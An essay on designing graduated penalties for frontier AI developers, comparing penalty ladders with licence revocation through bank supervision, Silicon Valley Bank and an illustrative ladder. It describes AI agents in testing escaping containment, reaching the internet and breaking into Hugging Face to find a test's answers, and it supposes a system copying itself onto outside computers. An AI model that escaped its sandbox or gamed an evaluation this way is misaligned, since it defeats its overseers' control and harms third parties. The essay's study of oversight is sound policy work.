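Under a capital or insurance requirement, a developer with revenue of $10 billion would, according to the table, hold $600 million in the green zone and $800 million in the red. The extra cost would give it a reason to avoid errors, and people harmed by its models could claim against that capital or insurance. But a requirement based on revenue would let a small company with a very dangerous model hold little capital, and one based on risk would need the developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody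 can check. Even $800 million is less than the $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophe under the state laws. Bank capital works because depositors' losses are in money and can be repaid, but money can't make up for deaths.

Under compulsory insurance, insurers would set the premiums and have a reason to inspect developers and charge more after errors. They could probably do this for common harms, such as a break-in at another company. For catastrophes, they would have almost no past claims to work from and would cap their payouts.

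A fine can also scale with the size of the project. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximum as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If the computing power cost $500 million, the maximum would be $50 million and then $150 million. This scale is steeper than Basel's, but paying the fine would not make the model safer.

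A larger safety margin comes closest to the Basel method because the penalty corrects the error. A developer whose safeguard claims had often proved wrong would have to meet a stricter limit than one with a good record. To show with 95% confidence that a filter fails in at most 1% of attempts, a tester needs 299 independent attempts without a failure. A limit of 0.75% takes 398, about a third more. The testing is cheap, though building a filter that passes could be expensive. A regulator could also add a margin to capability thresholds. If safeguards become compulsory when a model scores 60 on a test of hacking skill, a developer whose forecasts have been ten points too low could be required to apply them at 50.

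*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes three figures that could serve as the base for a penalty multiplier: hours of adversarial testing, the computing power at risk, and a score for how robustly a model keeps to its intended behaviour. But its safeguards tighten with growth, so a developer with a long record of errors would face the same requirement as an accurate one of the same size. A regulator could combine this approach with Basel's by multiplying the required hours of testing after errors. However, a developer can easily accumulate hours of testing without finding anything.

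A regulator can restrict access to a model when its safeguards fail more often than the developer claimed. Suppose attackers try to misuse a model 10,000 times a month, and the developer claims that its filter fails 1% of the time, which would let about 100 attempts succeed. If the true rate is 2%, about 200 succeed. Restricting access until attackers can make only 5,000 attempts a month brings the number back to about 100. The developer loses revenue roughly in proportion to the restriction, which the regulator can reverse quickly. The government's lists of trusted organisations in June were a crude version of this.

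The arithmetic works for harms that add up, such as fraud. It is less reassuring if a single successful attack could be catastrophic, because a capable attacker may be among the remaining users. Whoever draws up the list also gains considerable power over the market. Altman accepted the need for extensive testing but disliked the idea of the government choosing customers, and OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

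**More outside evaluation** is the mildest option, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it for its lower steps. It suits cases where the evidence against a developer is weak, because an unnecessary inspection burdens an accurate developer little and may show whether the error was bad luck. But inspection doesn't reduce the danger until someone acts on the results, and there are too few qualified evaluators to do much more of it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that no healthy market for independent verification exists yet.

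Outside evaluation is also the only one of these measures that could easily cover models still in testing, where the break-ins of 2026 happened. Limits on customers and safety margins before release come too late if a system escapes during testing.

### Supervisors with continuing access

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes relying less on fixed penalties and more on officials with standing authority over each developer. He defines supervision as the power to gather information combined with the discretion to act on it, both of which come from bank regulation. Supervisors could read internal documents, attend meetings, question employees at any level and examine new products before release, all without first opening a formal investigation.

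The law would ban certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials would begin with regular reports on tests and safeguards and share good practice among companies. If they found a serious risk, they could give informal guidance, require changes or delay a release. In extreme cases, they could revoke the developer's licence.

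Wills argues that many of the worst dangers of AI are still speculative, so detailed rules might restrict harmless work and miss the real problem, and would soon be out of date. Officials with continuing access can learn before they intervene, and can see how a developer uses its models internally before anything reaches the public. Companies have a reason to cooperate because an open company can expect lighter oversight. Wills points to aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where companies also know more than their regulators.

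The longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve their aim, supervision could achieve it, and the aim matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion. It concludes that these conditions hold for developers of the most capable AI systems.

Wills acknowledges serious drawbacks. Supervisors may grow too deferential to companies that can offer them much higher salaries, or may act arbitrarily or too harshly. Companies may not know how to comply, and their secrets become easier to steal once a government agency holds copies.

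Bank supervisors can act on a careless mistake in a model even if it barely changes the number of exceptions. A supervisor inside an AI company could likewise respond to an unread log or an unchecked test environment before either caused an incident. But without a published scale of penalties, a developer can't predict the consequences of its next error. Bank supervision combines discretion with such a scale, which the Basel Committee published in advance.

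ARI's proposal limits officials' discretion more tightly. A dedicated team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks, would examine each developer. It would check whether the developer follows its own framework and whether that framework meets minimum federal standards. The second check could catch a developer that follows an inadequate framework.

An emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the June directive to Anthropic would have expired on the afternoon of 15 June unless the government had gone to court to justify the directive.

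ARI would also have developers stop further work or release whenever someone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, until the dispute is resolved. As in the yellow zone, doubt would count against the developer. But a halt could cost much more than a 13% rise in capital, and the blueprint doesn't specify how strong an objection must be. ARI's approach to reporting is more lenient than a simple count of incidents. Developers would not be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone, and those that found and corrected errors in their own filings in good faith would be protected. They could still be penalized for breaking the standards, but ARI sets no amounts and no scale for repeated errors.

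## Whether a ladder is more credible than revocation alone

The harshest penalty a regulator could impose on an AI developer is to revoke its permission to train or release powerful models. The threat is credible if the developer expects the regulator to carry it out. It deters carelessness roughly in proportion to the size of the loss multiplied by the probability the developer assigns to revocation.

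A larger penalty can deter less than a smaller one if the regulator is less likely to impose it. Suppose revocation would mean a loss of 100 for the developer, and the developer thinks the regulator would revoke after 2% of errors. Its expected loss from an error is then 2. If the developer thinks the regulator would impose a smaller penalty of 5 after 60% of errors, the expected loss from that penalty is 3, which is 50% higher.

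The two chances differ because the sanctions cost the regulator different amounts. Revocation takes a service away from customers who did nothing wrong, invites a lawsuit, and may help a competitor that is no safer. It is also embarrassing if the developer turns out to have been right. Suppose that wrongly punishing an accurate developer is C times as bad as leaving a faulty one alone. The regulator should then act only if the chance that the developer is at fault is above

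C ÷ (C + 1)

If C is 9 for revocation, meaning a wrongful revocation is nine times as bad as a missed fault, the regulator has to be 90% sure the model is faulty. If an unnecessary inspection is a quarter as bad as a missed fault, the regulator needs to be only 20% sure to inspect. In the earlier example, about one in four banks with exactly five exceptions had a faulty model, which is enough to justify an inspection but far below the threshold for revocation.

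### When closing the bank was the main remedy

US bank supervisors once had almost no penalty except revocation. Under the National Banking Act of 1863, the Comptroller of the Currency, who chartered national banks, could close a bank that broke the Act's requirements. According to Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, closing a bank over a modest breach would often have reduced credit to the local economy, so the Comptroller let violations pass. If a bank was reckless but had broken none of the Act's requirements, the Comptroller had no legal response. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) could at first only end a bank's insurance, which would have closed the bank almost as quickly.

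In 1966 Congress let bank regulators order banks to stop unsafe practices and remove the officials responsible, and in 1978 it let them impose fines. Tarullo describes the earlier legal remedies as "often too drastic to be invoked".

Before regulators had smaller remedies, examiners often persuaded banks to change their practices by threatening closure. The history is good evidence that regulators hesitate to use a remedy out of proportion to the fault. It is weaker evidence that smaller remedies made banks safer, because the threat of closure already had some effect and Congress changed many other banking rules in the same decades.

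### Why smaller steps may deter more

The standard argument for graduated sanctions comes from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), which arranges a regulator's options in a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, followed by warning letters, fines, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the tip, revocation. The regulator starts at the base with nearly every firm and moves up only if the firm doesn't respond. This is useful when the regulator can't tell in advance which firms are careless, which are calculating and which have made an honest mistake, because their responses to the early steps help to distinguish them.

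The levels also support each other. A firm listens to persuasion because it knows harsher penalties can follow, and a regulator that has already tried milder measures can more easily defend a severe one in court and in public. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, argued that regulators can speak softly if they carry big sticks, but that they need a hierarchy of lesser sanctions as well as the big sticks. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, accepted that a pyramid needs a big stick at its peak and that big sticks are expensive.

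In this approach, regulators also move back down when a firm responds well, as Gunningham (2023) notes. A Basel plus factor instead depends mainly on the number of exceptions, so a cooperative bank with seven exceptions usually gets the same plus factor as a grudging one. AI developers may have only one or two errors to count, so a regulator may learn more from how a developer responds to the first error than from the error itself.

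George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) gives a reason for graduated penalties that holds even if the regulator never hesitates to revoke. If a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, he may as well steal $5,000. Worse offences should therefore always bring heavier penalties, to preserve what Stigler called marginal deterrence. If revocation is the only sanction, a developer that has already made an error serious enough to lose its permission has nothing more to lose by making a worse one or hiding the first, and errors too small for revocation go unpunished. The Basel scale also lacks marginal deterrence above ten exceptions, where the multiplier stops rising.

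A ladder can also make things worse if its steps are badly spaced, because a regulator reluctant to revoke may settle for a smaller sanction. The table extends the invented numbers to a severe error. A regulator with no alternative might revoke 30% of the time, but one that can impose a smaller sanction might revoke 10% of the time and impose the smaller sanction 80% of the time.

| Error | Revocation alone | Ladder with one small step (loss of 5) | Ladder that also has a suspension (loss of 40) |
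|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2% × 100 = 2 | 60% × 5 = 3 | 60% × 5 = 3 |
| Severe | 30% × 100 = 30 | 10% × 100 + 80% × 5 = 14 | 10% × 100 + 80% × 40 = 42 |

If the only penalty short of revocation is light, the ladder halves the deterrent against the errors that matter most. It helps with both kinds of error only if the penalty just below revocation is severe.

### A pledge to pause

Anthropic made an all-or-nothing safety commitment that did not last. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The company dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

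A company with a long lead loses little by pausing, but one with a close rival could lose its position. Anthropic therefore weakened the pledge for the case in which keeping it would have hurt the company most, as the argument about credibility would lead one to expect. But no regulator enforced Anthropic's promise, so the episode is better evidence about voluntary promises than about legal threats. Anthropic might also have weakened a promise of smaller steps. A regulator doesn't lose market share when it orders a pause, although companies that do may lobby against the order.

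### Fines that become prices

A small penalty can also do harm if people treat it as the price of an offence. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, six of which began to fine parents ten shekels, less than $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting seem to have concluded that they were buying a service.

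An AI developer could draw the same conclusion. Suppose it would earn $20 million by releasing a model a month early, without finishing a promised test. If it had a 60% chance of receiving New York's maximum first fine of $1 million, its expected cost would be $600,000. At those odds, the fine would have to be above $33 million to cancel the gain. Even then, the developer might come to see skipping the test as a business decision with a known cost, and skip it whenever the gain was large enough.

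The day-care result depended on a small fine and on parents' sense of obligation to the teachers, so it may not carry over to companies whose lawyers already estimate the cost of legal risks. Still, the objection is a good reason to avoid fines on the lower steps. A regulator can instead take away what the developer gained from the error. If the developer can't release the model until it has finished the test, it can't get the extra month of sales by paying a fine. The Basel plus factor comes close to this for small errors, because it works more as a correction than as a fine.

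### Slow steps at Silicon Valley Bank

A regulator with many small steps may spend so long on them that it never reaches the steps that would make a difference. This happened at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion of assets.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Because 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after that. The California regulator closed it on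 the morning of 10 March.

The bank's supervisors had been using the lower steps of the ladder for years. They could issue a "matter requiring attention", then a "matter requiring immediate attention", then take informal enforcement action, such as getting a written commitment from the bank, and finally impose a formal order or a fine. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, had issued 54 findings to the bank's parent company since 2019, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022. *Bank Supervision* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that supervisors began an informal enforcement action in July 2022. They had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later.

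Under the supervisors' own rules, examiners were to consider how many findings were open and how serious they were, but no set number or level of seriousness required them to escalate. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, a summary of its internal review, calls the approach at the bank "too deliberative" and too focused on gathering more evidence. Policies that put a heavier burden of proof on supervisors had also made them slower and more reluctant to escalate. The bank kept a satisfactory rating for management from 2017 to 2021, although examiners had repeatedly criticised its risk management.

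Tarullo also concludes from the published documents that examiners concentrated on the bank's process for managing the risk of withdrawals and paid little attention to how exposed it already was. When the bank's own models gave unfavourable results, it changed the models' assumptions instead of its practices. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning sign, yet the supervisors took no quick or tough action.

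Silicon Valley Bank was subject to another ladder that did have fixed triggers. A US law known as prompt corrective action requires supervisors to impose increasingly severe restrictions as a bank's capital falls. But the triggers never applied. The rules did not make the parent company count most of the fall in the value of its bonds, so its main capital ratio was 12% at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of similar size.

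Both failures are evidence against a badly designed ladder, but not evidence for revocation alone. Supervisors who took eight months over an informal agreement would hardly have closed a bank with a satisfactory rating in 2021. They seem to have lacked a deadline for escalating. In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider escalating any serious concern still open at the end of an examination cycle. Under that rule, examiners would have considered escalating as early as 2019 at Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. The FDIC took its first enforcement action against Signature the day before it failed.

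The Federal Reserve defended examiners' discretion, arguing that specific criteria leave little room to respond to new risks. GAO nevertheless recommended measurable criteria, along with automatic triggers for problems other than low capital, such as interest-rate risk and poor management. FDIC officials pointed out that such triggers are difficult to design because the factors behind one crisis may not matter in the next. According to GAO, Congress had not acted by February 2026, and the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures in August 2026.

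Tarullo also warns against reading too much into such cases. Supervisors' papers are confidential, and outsiders see them only after a bank fails, so nobody can count the banks that supervisors kept from failing through the same slow steps.

### No time to climb

Silicon Valley Bank's problems built up over years, but an AI system might do serious harm in days, before the regulator had taken a single step.

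A ladder works only for dangers that usually give several warnings before causing serious harm. Suppose a regulator halts a developer's tests after its third containment failure, and each failure has an independent 10% chance of causing serious harm. The chance that the halt comes before any serious harm is 0.9³, or 73%. If each failure has a 50% chance of causing serious harm, that chance falls to 12.5%.

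Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* about companies that use AI agents, such as banks and online platforms. They conclude that supervising after the fact stops working for managing risk once systems act on their own, and that regulators should become active instead of reactive. A ladder for AI developers would therefore have to respond to near-misses instead of harm, and do so within days, because a quarterly count like Basel's would be far too slow.

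Revocation alone has the same problem to a greater degree, because a regulator that waits for evidence strong enough to justify it will usually be waiting for the harm. The threat of revocation may make a developer more careful beforehand, but a ladder with revocation at the top carries the same threat. The ladder must not require the regulator to start at the bottom, because a letter asking for an explanation within two weeks would not help if a system were copying itself onto computers outside the company.

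### When everyone fails at once

Regulators waived the Basel penalty in 2020, when many banks failed their backtests together. An AI regulator would face the same pressure to waive penalties, because developers train their systems in similar ways and an attack that gets past one filter may get past the rest. If a new method defeated five companies' filters in the same week, a regulator that could only revoke would probably do nothing, since withdrawing all five companies' models would cut off hospitals, software firms and government offices on the same day.

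The argument for waivers is weaker for AI developers than for banks, though. A higher capital requirement can deepen a crash, but checking customers' identities after an attack on filters reduces the harm and is most needed when every filter has failed.

A regulator could therefore separate protection from blame. Every developer with a broken filter would have to restrict its model until it had repaired the filter. The failure would count towards the next step on the ladder only for developers that did clearly worse than the others or took longer to repair their filters. This resembles the peer comparison that Begley and colleagues suggested for banks.

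### Whether anyone can check

All of this assumes that a regulator can see what a developer is doing. Koonin (2026) doubts this in *Regulating AI Development*. Making a nuclear weapon takes factories and rare materials that inspectors can find, whereas a company training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather. Anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. Koonin also thinks the comparison with banks fails. A bank can't escape its supervisor because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but a developer that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its model for anyone to run.

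Koonin's argument is mainly about controlling AI development worldwide, and it is a strong argument against attempting that. No ladder of penalties would reach a secret project or a hostile government. But a handful of well-known companies build many of the most capable systems. A regulator can find them without satellites, though it needs access to their logs and permission to test their safeguards. Koonin sees merit in examiners of this kind. He would have developers keep detailed records of tests and incidents for a government body, which could require them to reduce a risk before it became a public crisis.

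Revocation gives a developer a much stronger reason to move abroad than a lighter penalty, such as having to admit an inspector once a week. Moving would not free it from every regulator, though, because the EU's rules apply to models on sale in the EU wherever the developer is based.

Publication is the harder case. Once a developer has put a model on the internet for anyone to copy, neither an inspector nor a court can get it back. Both systems are then useless for that model, so any effective check has to come before release.

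### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below illustrates how these points could fit together. No government has proposed it, and its step names, numbers and deadlines are examples. It assumes that the law requires large developers to have permission to train or release models above a certain size.

| Step | What triggers it | What follows | The way back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspection | One containment failure that harms nobody outside, or 5–9 failures in 250 independent attempts on a safeguard with a claimed failure rate of 1% | A report within 72 hours and a written cause within 14 days; an outside evaluator reads the test logs every week | Six months without another failure |
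| 2. Partial stop | A cause still unexplained or unrepaired after 14 days, the same fault again, or 10 or more failures in the 250 attempts | The developer stops that kind of test, or limits the model to customers whose identity it has checked | An outside evaluator confirms the repair; the developer then spends six months on step 1 |
| 3. Suspension | A system breaks into another organisation, or the developer ignores step 2 | No new releases, and no tests of that kind on any of its most capable models | The regulator approves a plan for all similar tests; the developer then returns to step 2 |
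| 4. Revocation | Deliberate concealment, a breach of the suspension, or a system that the developer can't bring back under control | The developer loses permission to train or release models above the threshold | A new application after a year, with evidence from an outside evaluator |

A regulator would normally start at the step that matches the trigger. A developer that hides a break-in would go straight to revocation, even if its record had been clean. In an emergency, the regulator could halt a system first and hear objections afterwards, but a court would have to approve any halt that lasted beyond a set time limit.

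The burden of proof would shift from the developer to the regulator as the penalties get heavier. At the first two steps, the regulator would only have to show that the trigger occurred, and the developer would have to show that the fault was trivial or that it had fixed the problem. This follows the Basel yellow zone, where the bank had to explain its exceptions, and it avoids the slow evidence-gathering that delayed supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank. For a suspension, the developer would still have to show that its tests are safe, but it could appeal to a court immediately. For revocation, the regulator would have to prove its case.

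The regulator states in advance that several failures with one cause count as one failure. The first penalty must be mild, because honest developers will often incur it. In the earlier example of 141,006 test runs, a developer whose claim of one failure per 100,000 runs was exactly right would have a 76% chance of at least one failure. The second penalty depends mostly on what the developer does after a failure, so a careful developer can avoid it even in an unlucky year.

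The ladder has no fines, except possibly for late reports. A developer that finds its own fault and reports it in time pays nothing but still has to accept the inspection, as a nuclear plant does. Developers therefore have some reason to hide small faults to avoid weekly inspections, so the penalty for concealment has to be far heavier than the inspections.

The triggers also work only if the regulator has chosen the right things to watch. A regulator who watched only filters would have seen nothing wrong before the break-ins of 2026, just as supervisors who watched capital thought Silicon Valley Bank was healthy. The regulator would need to revise the list each year and keep some power to act on dangers that aren't on it.

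### The Hugging Face incident under both systems

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test case because signs of trouble had appeared weeks earlier. The table applies both systems to the known dates.

| Date | What happened | Under the illustrative ladder | Under revocation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet, which they were not supposed to do | Step 1: a report within days and a written cause by mid-June | No victim, so almost certainly no action |
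| Early July | The agents' activity caused an outage; staff repaired the service and the tests resumed | Step 2, if OpenAI had not closed the route it saw in May: the tests stay stopped | No action |
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face | Prevented if the tests had stopped; otherwise step 3 as soon as anyone found out | The regulator doesn't know yet |
| 16–20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI connected its agents to it | Step 3: suspension of similar tests and of new releases | The regulator must decide whether to revoke |

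On this timetable, the ladder would have given the regulator a chance to stop the tests in mid-June, nearly four weeks before the break-in. The regulator would only have had to notice that OpenAI had not explained an internet connection that should not have existed, without needing to foresee the attack.

That chance depends on the first report. If the team that saw the problem in May had told nobody, or had thought the connection too minor to mention, the regulator would have learned about it when everyone else did, and the ladder would have started at step 3, after the damage. OpenAI might also have closed the route it knew about in May and passed the inspection, while the agents found another route. If there was an even chance of a report, and a 60% chance that a report would have led to a stop that held, the ladder would have had about a 30% chance of preventing the break-in. These figures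 are guesses, but any reasonable numbers would put the chance well short of certainty.

Stopping the tests would also have meant losing information that OpenAI and the regulator both need about how good the company's systems were at hacking. A sensible second step would let the developer continue testing on computers with no outside connection, provided someone else had checked that they were isolated.

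If revocation were its only penalty, the regulator would have no proportionate response in May and a very hard choice in late July. It could withdraw OpenAI's permission over a break-in whose main purpose was to find the answers to a test, which would cut off customers who had no connection with the tests. Revocation would end the danger from further tests more surely than a suspension would. Or the regulator could do nothing, and other developers would learn that a developer can keep its permission after a break-in at another company. The June order against Anthropic shows that a government will sometimes take a model away from customers, but the order was based on national security, and the government lifted it after 18 days.

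Revocation alone works better than a ladder only if the threat would have changed OpenAI's behaviour beforehand. If OpenAI had put the chance of losing its permission after a break-in at 30%, it would have had a strong reason to run its monitoring system on every test, and the system might then have raised the alarm before the break-in happened. At 2%, the threat would have added little to the reasons it already had. Nobody outside the company knows what chance its managers would have assumed, and the managers themselves would be guessing until a regulator had revoked a developer's permission at least once.
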